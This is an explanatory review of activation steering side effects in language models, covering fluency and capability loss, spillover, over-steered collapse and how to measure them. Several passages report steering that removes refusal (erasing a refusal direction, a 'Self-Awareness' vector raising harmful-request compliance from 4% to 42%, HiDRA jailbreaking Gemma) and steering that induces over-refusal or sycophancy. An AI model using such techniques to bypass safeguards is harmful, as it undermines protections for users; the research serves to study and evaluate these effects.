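# Side Effects of Activation Steering: Fluency Loss, Capability Loss and Unintended Changes in Behavior

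## What steering adds to a model and what it can damage

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The addition takes almost no compute, and users can strengthen, weaken or reverse it. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and applied it to Meta's chat model Llama 2 7B. When they suggested that people should eat only dessert, the model called this a great idea with the vector added, but declined to recommend the diet with the vector subtracted, citing the sugar, calories and fat.

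Sycophancy is the target behavior here, meaning the behavior that the person steering wants to change. Any other change the vector causes is a side effect. Understanding why side effects arise requires knowing where in the model the vector is added.

### The residual stream and the steering equation

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each token's vector holds 4,096 numbers. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network (the MLP) processes each token separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. In simplified form, following Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*:

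x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Steering puts one more term into the sum:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation of a token at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength of the push and whether it goes along v or against it. Every later layer computes its updates from h′ instead of h, so a single addition in the middle of the model can affect all the layers after it. Studies differ in which tokens they steer. Panickssery and colleagues steered every position after the user's prompt, while *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, steered only the last token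 of the prompt.

### Where the vectors come from

The commonest recipe takes an average. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, each in two copies that differ only in the answer letter at the end. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for short-sightedness: would the model prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week? One copy ends with the letter for the 10 dollars, the other with the letter for the 100. The model reads both, and the researcher records the activation at the answer letter in one layer, subtracts one from the other, and averages the differences over many questions:

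v = average of [h(question + matching answer) − h(question + opposite answer)]

Averaging the differences across pairs tends to cancel what is specific to any single question and keep what the pairs have in common. The result is a mean-difference vector, and the full method is called contrastive activation addition (CAA). Its weakness is that the average keeps anything that differs consistently between the two sets, whether or not the researcher intended it. If the short-sighted answer were always (A), the vector would partly represent the letter A.

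A sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields vectors without any such pairs. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. An encoder maps each activation to a list of numbers, one per feature and most of them zero. A decoder then adds up one direction for each nonzero number to approximate the original activation, and any of these directions can serve as v. Training penalizes both poor reconstruction and the use of many features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs with millions of features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. The features come without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

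The mean-difference vector that matters most for safety is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues computed it by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. They repeated this at each layer and at several token positions, then kept the vector that controlled refusal best with the least other change. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B responded to a request for three benefits of yoga by saying that yoga was potentially dangerous. Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found geometrically distinct directions for them, although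 steering along any of these produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

### Strength relative to the activation norm

The strength of steering depends on the norm (length) of the added vector relative to the norm of the activation it is added to, so the coefficient α means little by itself.

Take an activation of norm 100 and a steering vector of length 1 at right angles to it. With α = 50, the sum points about 27 degrees away from the original activation and has norm 112. With α = 200 it points about 63 degrees away and has norm 224, and the steering vector now outweighs everything the model had computed up to that layer. The general rule is Pythagoras: the tangent of the angle is α divided by the norm of h, and the new norm is the square root of ‖h‖² + α². The same α = 50 would turn an activation of norm 1,000 by only 3 degrees, and one of norm 10 by 79. (If v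 already points partly along h, the activation turns less and lengthens more.)

Activation norms differ widely between layers and models. A 2023 forum post, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured average growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, or roughly a factor of eight over its 48 layers. Norms also rise with model size, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), yet papers have usually reported coefficients in raw units. Number format can matter too. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, a Qwen model compressed to four bits had a norm of about 430 at layer 10, compared with about 50 for uncompressed models. The study's α of 40 to 60 was therefore 0.09 to 0.14 of the norm. In an uncompressed model, α = 60 would add a vector longer than the activation itself.

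Stating steering strength as a fraction of activation length solves this problem. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. A strength of 0.2 then means that the added vector is one fifth as long as a typical activation, which it turns by about 11 degrees if the two are perpendicular. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead scales the added vector to the length of each token's activation, so that it is proportionate for both long and short activations.

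Raj's version assumes that a layer has a typical norm, which is mostly true. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that, past the first three layers, the standard deviation of the norms was at most 8.5% of their mean in the four main models and at most 14.6% across all eight tested. But Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found much wider variation in Gemma models, and in Llama and Qwen the first token of a prompt has norms unlike those of the other tokens.

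Aparin and Gaintseva also give a reason to track both the angle and the norm in the worked example. They trained simple classifiers to detect concepts such as sentiment and toxicity from activations. Classifiers given only the direction of an activation did about as well as those given all of it, but those given only the norm did little better than chance. So the change in angle seems to produce the intended effect. The norm still affected the steered model's fluency, and α changes both the angle and the norm.

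Using a relative strength makes experiments comparable, but a value that is safe in one setting may not be safe in another. Raj still had to choose the layer and coefficient separately for each model and behavior.

### Why a push toward one behavior changes others

Braun offers two explanations for the damage, both as hypotheses.

Steering may push an activation outside the range that later layers received in training. Each layer learns to process the activations that earlier layers produce, and these fill only a small part of the available space. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe these activations as lying on or near a thin curved surface, called a manifold. A short step along v keeps the activation close to the manifold, but a long one moves it away, and later layers must then process an input unlike any they received in training.

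To test the idea, Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility as they varied α. Preference was how much more probability the model assigned to an answer with the target concept than to a matched answer with its opposite. Utility was the total probability it assigned to the two answers, both of which were sensible. As α increased, preference rose roughly in a straight line at first and then flattened. Utility was highest near α = 0 and fell on both sides. This pattern would be expected if distance from the surface does the harm, since adding and subtracting a vector both move away from it. However, Xu and colleagues assumed that the surface exists. Curves derived from that assumption fitted the data well, but this is weaker evidence than locating the surface and measuring the distance from it.

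Direct checks of whether a steered activation is still normal for the model are hard to do properly. *Rule vs. Consequence* reports that at its usual strength, 94.2% of the steered activation's dimensions stayed within three standard deviations of their unsteered average. This is reassuring about a push of 0.14, but the check examines each dimension separately. An activation can be ordinary in nearly every dimension and still be a combination that the model never produces.

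The other explanation is that v carries more than one concept. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another, and a language model appears to represent far more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, which Templeton and colleagues take as their starting point, networks represent the extra concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles, so the concepts overlap slightly. If another concept has direction w, adding αv moves the activation along w by α times the cosine of the angle between v and w. At α = 50 and a cosine of 0.1, the shift is 5 units, and similar small shifts happen along a great many other directions at once. How much behavior changes depends on how later layers respond to those shifts, and their response is not proportional to the size of the shifts.

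Some overlap occurs because the concepts themselves are related, not because the model has too few dimensions. Toxic text is usually negative in tone, as Braun notes, so a vector for toxicity will tend to carry negative sentiment too. Braun also cites a 2023 finding that steering toward positive sentiment made a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

Both kinds of damage grow with the steering strength α, but they need different fixes. Lowering α keeps the activation closer to those the model normally produces. It doesn't change the overlap between concepts, because halving α halves both the wanted shift and the unwanted one. Removing the overlap requires changing the steering vector v.

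### Four kinds of cost

Early steering papers often did not report degradation. Panickssery and colleagues, a partial exception, ran their steered models on ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and saw little change. They also noticed that larger multipliers made the text worse, so they kept the multipliers small. Researchers who had tested several steering methods argued in "A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs", a post on the Alignment Forum, that many papers either did not measure degradation or measured it in ways that understated it. They asked for routine checks on small versions of standard benchmarks and on how well the steered model predicts good prose.

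In a November 2026 study, Raj steered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviors, looking for settings that lowered scores by no more than 3 percentage points on any of three benchmarks, including MMLU. Raj then measured effects that those limits did not cover. The results illustrate three of the four side effects that matter throughout research on steering.

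- Fluency: the text becomes less natural, and at high strengths repetitive or incoherent. Under Raj's settings perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63% on average.
- Capability: the model knows less or reasons worse. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, though Raj used only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings.
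- Spillover: a specific behavior that nobody targeted shifts. In a separate test at a strength of 0.2, Raj steered toward one behavior and measured the other six. At the most sensitive depth the probability of the answer matching an untargeted behavior moved by about 3.6 points on average. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes such shifts as systematic but highly asymmetric.
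- Refusal: the model answers more harmful requests, or turns away more harmless ones. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a vector for "Self-Awareness", and the share of harmful requests it answered went from 4% to 42%.

Refusal has its own heading, though it could count as spillover, because damage to it can be dangerous even when the text stays fluent and test scores hold up. The Qwen figure is extreme. Without a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), most of the vectors that Li and colleagues tried moved the rate by less than 15 points, and some lowered it.

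## Measuring fluency loss: perplexity, repetition counts and judges

A steered model may repeat itself, write ungrammatically, drift from the question, or produce fluent but false sentences. No single metric measures all of these problems, and the most common one, perplexity, can improve while the text gets worse.

### Perplexity and its two uses

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text token by token, and at each position the researcher records the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. For a text of T tokens:

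perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)] )

Each probability depends on all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the average log-probability is −2 nats, perplexity is e², or 7.4, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. At −3 nats, perplexity is 20.1. Small percentage changes in perplexity therefore correspond to very small changes in average log-probability per token. The average rise of 6.63% that Raj measured amounts to 0.06 nats per token.

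Perplexity is calculated for one model on one text. With steering, there are two models to choose from, with and without the vector, and several possible texts. Papers use "perplexity" for different combinations of these.

In one use, the steered model reads a fixed reference text, such as encyclopedia articles. This tests whether it can still predict good prose. In the other, the steered model writes something and an unsteered model reads it. This tests whether the output looks normal. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) takes the second route: it averages the negative log-probabilities that the unsteered model, given the same question, assigns to the steered answer. (It reports this average directly, without the exponential, because it scales more readably with steering strength.)

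For the second use, the scoring model must run without the steering vector. A steered model that scores its own output has the same bias that produced the text, so its perplexity misses part of the damage. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) removed the steering before scoring answers with Llama 3.2 3B, and found a mean perplexity of 2.27 for unsteered text and 2.48 for steered text. These values are hard to interpret on their own because a chat model's answers are highly predictable to a related chat model. By comparison, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model scores 9.0 on an ordinary neutral corpus. Only the change from the unsteered baseline, measured with the same scoring model, is worth comparing.

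### When a rise in perplexity is the intended effect

Steering a model away from toxic language should raise its perplexity on toxic text, because the model should now assign insults a lower probability. *Whispering Experts* (2024) weakens neurons associated with toxicity instead of adding a vector, but the measurement problem is the same. In Falcon-7B, perplexity rose by 0.5 on a neutral corpus and by 140.9, from a base of 171.0, on a toxic one. Averaging the two increases would suggest severe damage, even though the small rise on the neutral corpus shows that the model kept its fluency in ordinary prose.

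The same thing happens with milder targets. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered a small Gemma model with an SAE feature for French and ran it over a random sample of texts. A French passage became the most predictable, and a Dutch passage became the least predictable. Reference text for a fluency test should therefore be unrelated to the target behavior.

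Measuring perplexity on web pages suits chat models poorly because they are trained to answer questions. Hao and colleagues instead had the unsteered Llama 3 8B answer a set of questions, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers under steering. They used CAA vectors for personality traits, political bias and safety-related tendencies such as power-seeking, all at a strength of 1. Perplexity got worse on almost every topic, and it did not improve on any topic with a second set of questions.

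Hao and colleagues' measurement supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that steering vectors harm performance even at small strengths. The reference answers came from the unsteered model, so any change in behavior makes them less probable, including the change the vector is meant to produce. A model steered toward honesty that now answers more honestly would score worse on this test. The test measures how far steering has moved the model from its old answers, which gives a rough upper bound on the damage but doesn't separate damage from the intended change.

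### When broken text scores well

A worse flaw of perplexity on the model's output is that repetition can lower it, because repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose a model writes a strange ten-token sentence with an average loss of 3 nats per token, a perplexity of 20.1, and then repeats it nine times. After the first copy, the scoring model can predict the repeats, and the loss might drop to 0.1 nats per token. The average loss over all 100 tokens is then 0.39 nats and the perplexity is 1.5, so the repetitive text scores as far more fluent than the single sentence.

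Repetitive text can also get a lower (better) perplexity than well-written text in real model outputs. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used prompting, fine-tuning and three kinds of steering to push four models to write about 60 concepts, such as carrots and golf. They tested a base and a chat version of each model, with sizes up to 14 billion parameters, and took 1,000 short texts for each combination of model, method and concept. They measured perplexity with a separate model, OLMo 2 13B. A text that repeated "carrots are carrot" six times scored 4.29. A well-written sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun scored 17.47, and a short, correct question about the sound of a carrot scored 50.31, the worst of the five examples.

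Across the 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency as rated by a large language model was zero. Perplexity was misleadingly low for the loops that steering produced and misleadingly high for the ornate prose that fine-tuning produced. This correlation compares different methods, so perplexity may still be informative within a sweep of a single vector's strength. Even there, perplexity can rise as the text becomes odd and then fall once it begins to loop, so a researcher who sees only the last point could mistake a collapsed model for a healthy one.

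Good text can have high perplexity if it is unusual, a problem known since before steering. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) describes a detoxification method whose output had roughly twice the perplexity of a rival's, but human raters ranked its fluency higher. When a prompt invites an insult, a polite reply is less predictable than a rude one, so it has higher perplexity.

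### Counting repetition

Loops are easy to detect by counting. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the usual measure, called distinct-n, is the share of n-grams in a text that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

The carrot loop has 18 words and so 17 pairs of neighboring words, but only three of the pairs are different: "carrots are", "are carrot" and "carrot carrots". Its distinct-2 is therefore 3/17, or 0.18, while a normal sentence of that length would score close to 1. Distinct-1 is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In the experiment by Macocco and colleagues, this ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency, the best of all the measures they tried that need little compute. *Selective Steering* (2026) counts repeated runs of four words and also measures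 how much the text compresses, since repetitive text shrinks more.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) gives the most detailed account of repetition under steering. It tested 13 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on summarizing chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers, mostly with 250 documents per setting. Mean-difference vectors, each built from about 50 to 100 pairs of contrasting texts, steered the summaries toward or away from a topic, positive sentiment, toxicity or simple language. The raw vectors were multiplied by strengths from −5 to 5. In every model, quality dropped substantially beyond a strength of 2 in either direction. For toxicity, the damage was already clear above 1.

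To check their automatic measures, Braun and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. The figures below are for steering toward simpler language.

| Steering strength | Judged fluency | Distinct-2 | Judged faithfulness to the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
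| 2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Fluency and distinct-2 fall together, mostly between steering strengths of 1 and 2. But at 0.5, distinct-2 drops by 0.05 while judged fluency does not drop. Simple language uses a smaller vocabulary, so it repeats more word pairs without being less fluent. A small fall in distinct-n may therefore come from the target behavior. Distinct-n also falls with length because longer texts reuse common words more, so comparisons should use texts of similar length.

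The opposite error, in which incoherent text scores well, is more serious. Shuffling the words of a good paragraph leaves its type-token ratio unchanged, while distinct-2 barely changes or even rises. Repetition counts detect loops and almost nothing else. Macocco and colleagues expect that the type-token ratio may lose its value once steering methods stop failing so crudely.

### Language models as judges

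An LLM judge scores the output against a written rubric. Most steering studies use a scale of 0 to 2 or 0 to 100. On the 0–2 fluency scale used by Macocco and colleagues, 0 means incomprehensible or repetitive text, 1 means noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 means nearly perfect text. The rubric tells the judge to ignore the text's relevance, which is scored on a separate scale.

Fluency and relevance need separate scores because a steered model can write fluently but off topic. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and the voices of famous scientists. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence, which covered both logic and fluency, averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 when the researchers instead prompted a model to adopt the behavior. Relevance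 to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

These gaps are large, but they are averages over all trials. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20, and both scores fell close to zero at the top of that range, while the target behavior peaked at low to moderate coefficients. If the averages include the whole range, as the description suggests, a different choice of coefficients would have given a different gap. The figures show that steering can severely damage an 8-billion-parameter model, but not how much damage it does at a setting that anybody would choose to use.

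Researchers often merge the judge's scores into one number, and the way they do it can hide broken text. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) takes the plain average of two 0–100 scores, one for the target concept and one for coherence. Gibberish full of the concept, with scores of 100 and 0, then gets 50, slightly more than a fluent answer with a coherence of 95 and no trace of the concept. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a comparison of 23 methods, use a harmonic mean of the scores for concept, relevance and fluency:

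overall = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency), or 0 if any score is 0

A text with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, whereas a plain average would give 1.33. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) applies the same rule. The rule protects against rewarding gibberish, but the combined score doesn't show which of the three scores fell, so any report of side effects should include the separate scores.

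### How far to trust the judges

Macocco and colleagues compared the scores of their judge, OLMo 2 32B, with their own ratings of 1,200 texts, which they made without knowing where the texts came from. For fluency, the kappa coefficient, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. The judge gave the same score as the humans in about 85% of cases and differed by the full two points in only 15 cases. Agreement on how well the texts followed the instruction was weaker, with a kappa of 0.46. The judge scored answers that merely restated the task too highly. For example, when asked to explain a belief, a model would define the word "belief", and the judge would give it full marks.

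Smaller checks gave similar results. *MetaSteer* (2026) measured agreement of about 0.70, on a related coefficient, between GPT-4o mini and one human annotator over 50 outputs. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gave its judge the cruder task of labeling each output as normal, related to the target concept or corrupted, and the labels matched a human's 94% of the time. So judges identify collapsed text fairly well, but they are less reliable at telling good text from slightly damaged text, which is the distinction that practical decisions depend on.

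The wording of the rubric also affects the result. Experiments usually stop the model after a fixed number of tokens, so many texts break off in the middle of a sentence. A judge may count that as a defect, so *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* tells its judge not to penalize a text for where it stops. Otherwise, a vector that makes answers longer would seem to make them less fluent.

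Some researchers replace the judge with a small classifier. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one trained on sentences labeled as grammatically acceptable or not, and counts a text as fluent if it scores at least 0.95. This is fast and takes little compute, but grammar is only a narrow part of fluency. In an experiment by Macocco and colleagues, a steered model kept repeating the grammatical sentence that if you are a carrot, then you are a carrot.

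### Do larger models hold up better?

Both judges and repetition counts suggest that larger models keep their fluency under stronger steering. Braun and colleagues found this consistently in their summaries. Hao and colleagues tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on 540 questions written to resemble those of users. The smaller model's coherence fell much faster as they raised the steering strength. On multiple-choice questions, positive steering increased the target behavior up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger one.

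This result is tentative. Hao and colleagues describe the larger model's curve as a horizontally stretched version of the smaller one's, but the same stretch could appear if a given coefficient were simply a weaker push in the larger model. They did not express strength as a fraction of the activation norm. The judge was Llama 3 70B, so the larger model was in effect grading its own output, and nobody checked the ratings against human ones. Their accuracy results also favor the smaller model. At a strength of 2, with vectors built from five or more examples, its scores on the knowledge test MMLU rose by 2 to 4%, while the larger model's fell by 7 to 14%. It is plausible that larger models stay more fluent under steering, but this does not guarantee that they stay as accurate.

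### Broken text that counts as successful steering

Errors in measuring fluency matter more because measures of the target behavior are often not independent of them. Macocco and colleagues scored how close each text was in meaning to the word "carrot". The loop scored 0.60, while a sensible passage about the plant's root and vitamin content scored 0.54, so a researcher who chose the steering strength with the highest concept score would choose the one that produced the loop.

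*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest examples. Its method, HiDRA, multiplies an activation by a random matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each number, adds the steering vector to the result, and then reverses the first two steps. The researchers used HiDRA to make Gemma 2 9B answer harmful requests. They used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to determine which of 100 answers counted as successes.

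With Pham and colleagues' standard function, the success rate was 0.90. Two alternatives, one that cubes each number and one that adds the cube to the number, reached 0.95 and 0.99. When the researchers read the answers, they found that these two had often produced degenerate text, with words or phrases repeating toward the end. The standard function also has a slope setting, and its highest success rate, 0.91, came at a slope of 0.3, where the answers were corrupt. Slopes from 0.5 to 0.9 scored 0.87 to 0.89 with far fewer broken answers. Choosing either the function or the slope by success rate alone would have selected a model that produced broken text.

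Fragments of harmful vocabulary can be enough to trigger a safety classifier. One cruder measure, used in *Selective Steering*, is the share of answers that contain a stock refusal phrase. Gibberish contains no such phrase, so this measure counts it as a non-refusal.

### Fluent text with invented facts

None of the fluency measures described so far would detect a well-written falsehood. Braun and colleagues found that as they increased the steering strength, invented facts appeared before repetition, and these facts fit the behavior the vector was meant to produce. For example, one news article reported that Finnair had backtracked on its claims about flying over Ukraine after criticism on social media. When steered toward positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, Llama 3.2 1B wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

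They counted contradictions of the source by hand in 25 summaries per setting. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced 4 without steering, 9 with positive sentiment steering and 10 with negative. The 8-billion-parameter model produced 1, 4 and 3 in the same settings. Steering for language complexity added fewer contradictions. The small model produced 5 when steered toward simpler language and 7 toward more complex language, and the larger model produced 2 toward more complex language. These counts are rough with so few summaries, but the difference makes sense. A model may have to make something up to turn bad news cheerful, but it can simplify the news without changing it.

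### A minimal recipe

These results support a fairly cheap routine for anyone who has to steer a model or judge a steered one.

A good test of fluency loss uses two sets of texts. The steered model reads a few hundred passages of neutral prose unrelated to the target behavior, and it answers 100 to 250 open-ended prompts like those it will get in use. The limit on answer length should be several hundred tokens, since loops may start late, and should stay the same at every steering strength.

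An evaluation should include strength zero and at least five other strengths in each direction that will be used, stated as fractions of the activation norm. The strengths should be closely spaced where the text starts to change. In the summarization study, fluency fell from 0.93 at strength 1 to 0.27 at strength 5, with most of the loss before strength 2. A researcher who tested only 1 and 5 would not have known where most of the loss occurred.

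At each strength, report three things next to the effect on the target behavior:

- distinct-2 on the answers, which registers loops at almost no cost;
- an LLM judge's scores for fluency and for relevance, kept separate, with a rubric that names repetition as a fault and excuses cut-off endings;
- the steered model's perplexity on the neutral prose, as a change from the unsteered value.

An outside model's perplexity on the answers can also help find word salad, as long as evaluators treat very low values as just as suspicious as very high ones. Counting contradictions helps too when the task has a source text. The next step is to read about 50 answers at the chosen strength, starting with those that scored highest on the target behavior, because Pham and colleagues found their broken answers there.

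## How over-steered text breaks down: repetition, fixation on a topic and language switching

As steering strength rises, text usually breaks down in a recognizable order. First the target concept appears where it doesn't belong, then the answer drifts away from the question, then phrases or single letters repeat, and finally the model writes noise or stops almost immediately. Not every model goes through all the stages. A steering vector can also switch the answer into another language, and the text may still be fluent.

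### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known example of the early stage is a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anthropic made it available to the public for 24 hours in May 2024, days after Templeton and colleagues published their SAE features. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model advised people with $10 to spend to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day, and when users asked what it imagined it looked like, it described the bridge. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) reports asking the model for pet pelican names. It first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's "striking orange color".

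These answers are fluent, and each still has the form the user asked for (a way to spend money, a story or a name). Only the content has changed, so a repetition count or a grammar check would not flag them. But the examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the model failed or how close it was to breaking down.

### The Eiffel Tower replication

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce the demonstration with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and measured the effects. Louapre took an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower from layer 15 of 32, scaled its direction to length 1, and added it with coefficients from 0 to about 15, roughly the typical activation norm at that layer.

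At each coefficient, the model answered 50 general instructions in up to 256 tokens each. An LLM judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, scored every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it referred to the Eiffel Tower, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. Louapre also tracked three measures that needed little computation: how improbable the answer was under the unsteered model, the share of its three-word sequences that were repeats, and whether it contained the word "eiffel".

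| Coefficient | Fraction of activation norm | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| below 5 | below 0.33 | Practically the same answers as without steering |
| 5 to 10 | 0.33 to 0.67 | More and more about the tower; fluency and relevance fell abruptly, mostly between 7 and 9 |
| above 10 | above 0.67 | Fewer references to the tower, then patterns such as "E E E E E" |

The concept disappears in the last row. Past a certain point, stronger steering produces less of the target behavior because the output is no longer coherent text.

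Louapre chose a coefficient of 8.5, or 0.57 of the activation norm, because it had the highest harmonic mean of the three judge scores. The range of good values was narrow and depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and wrote repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it gave an answer with at most a slight French theme at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11, so no single coefficient suits both prompts.

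In a larger test at 8.5, with 400 instructions and answers of up to 512 tokens, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. An unsteered model prompted to mention the Eiffel Tower every time scored 1.55 for fluency. The harmonic mean was 0.44 for steering and 1.67 for prompting.

The averages don't show how uneven the steered answers were. Each answer received three scores of 0, 1 or 2, so its harmonic mean is either 0 or at least 1. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at least 56% of the answers scored zero on one scale or more, because they didn't mention the tower, didn't answer the question or were broken text. Judged fluency fell as repetition rose, with a correlation of −0.9 between fluency and the share of repeated three-word sequences over the range of coefficients.

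Tuning helped somewhat. Clamping, which fixes the feature at a set value instead of adding to its current one, made the model mention the tower more often without lowering the other scores. Less random sampling and a mild penalty on words already used together reduced the loops and improved fluency. Louapre then steered two and eight Eiffel Tower features at once, in layers 11 to 23, and searched for the best mix of coefficients. Fluency and relevance rose a little, references to the tower fell a little, and the combined score barely changed. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best mix because the scores were noisy. About 20% of prompts still led to a score of zero on at least one scale, and the plain instruction still worked better.

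Anthropic reported steering Claude 3 Sonnet at 5 to 10 times a feature's highest recorded activation. The Eiffel Tower feature in Llama had a maximum of 4.77, so the equivalent range would be about 24 to 48, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Louapre has no explanation for the difference. One possibility is that the two models' features differ in size relative to the activation. In Llama, the feature's maximum was about a third of the activation norm. If it was a much smaller share in Claude 3 Sonnet, steering at ten times the maximum could still have changed the activation only moderately.

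### Loops, early endings and sudden onset

The 2026 workshop paper *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* examines such failures in the same Llama model, using mean-difference vectors for seven behaviors relevant to alignment. It distinguishes repetition collapse, where the text loops, from truncation collapse, where it ends too soon, and sets a numerical criterion for each. Collapse began abruptly, much as Louapre found when steering with an SAE feature, which is a very different kind of vector.

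Some of the seven behaviors collapsed more easily than others, and it mattered whether the vector was added or subtracted. This suggests that pushes of the same size don't always take the activation equally far from normal, since v and −v are the same size. One possible reason is that the activation already points partly along v, in which case adding v turns it by a different angle than subtracting v does. A strength that is safe for a vector may therefore not be safe for the same vector with its sign reversed.

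Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, found large differences between models when they measured broken text. They steered four chat models by adding sycophancy vectors of length 1 at three neighboring layers around layer 20, with ten coefficients from −6 to 30. They counted an answer as degenerate if it had fewer than 20 characters, if one token or short phrase dominated it, or if it was long but used few different words. They called a setting healthy if at most 20% of its answers were degenerate, and crashed if 80% or more were degenerate in all five versions of the prompt.

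| Model | Healthy | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.5 to 2.5 | −6, and 6 or more |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.5 to 2.5 | 20 or more |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −6 to 30 | never |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −6 to 30 | never |

Llama again responded differently to the two signs, exceeding the 20% limit in all five versions of the prompt at −6 but in only three at +6. Louapre found that activation norms in this model roughly equal the layer number, so the norm at layer 20 would be about 20. If so, a coefficient of 6 is about 0.3 of the norm and a coefficient of 20 is about equal to it, at each of three layers. Qwen's tolerance is harder to interpret because its activations may just have larger norms.

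At coefficients of 20 and above, Phi instead usually kept writing coherent text without finishing. Between 87% and 92% of its answers reached the 512-token limit, but fewer than 2% were degenerate. This is the opposite of truncation collapse, and a test that detects only loops and very short answers would miss it.

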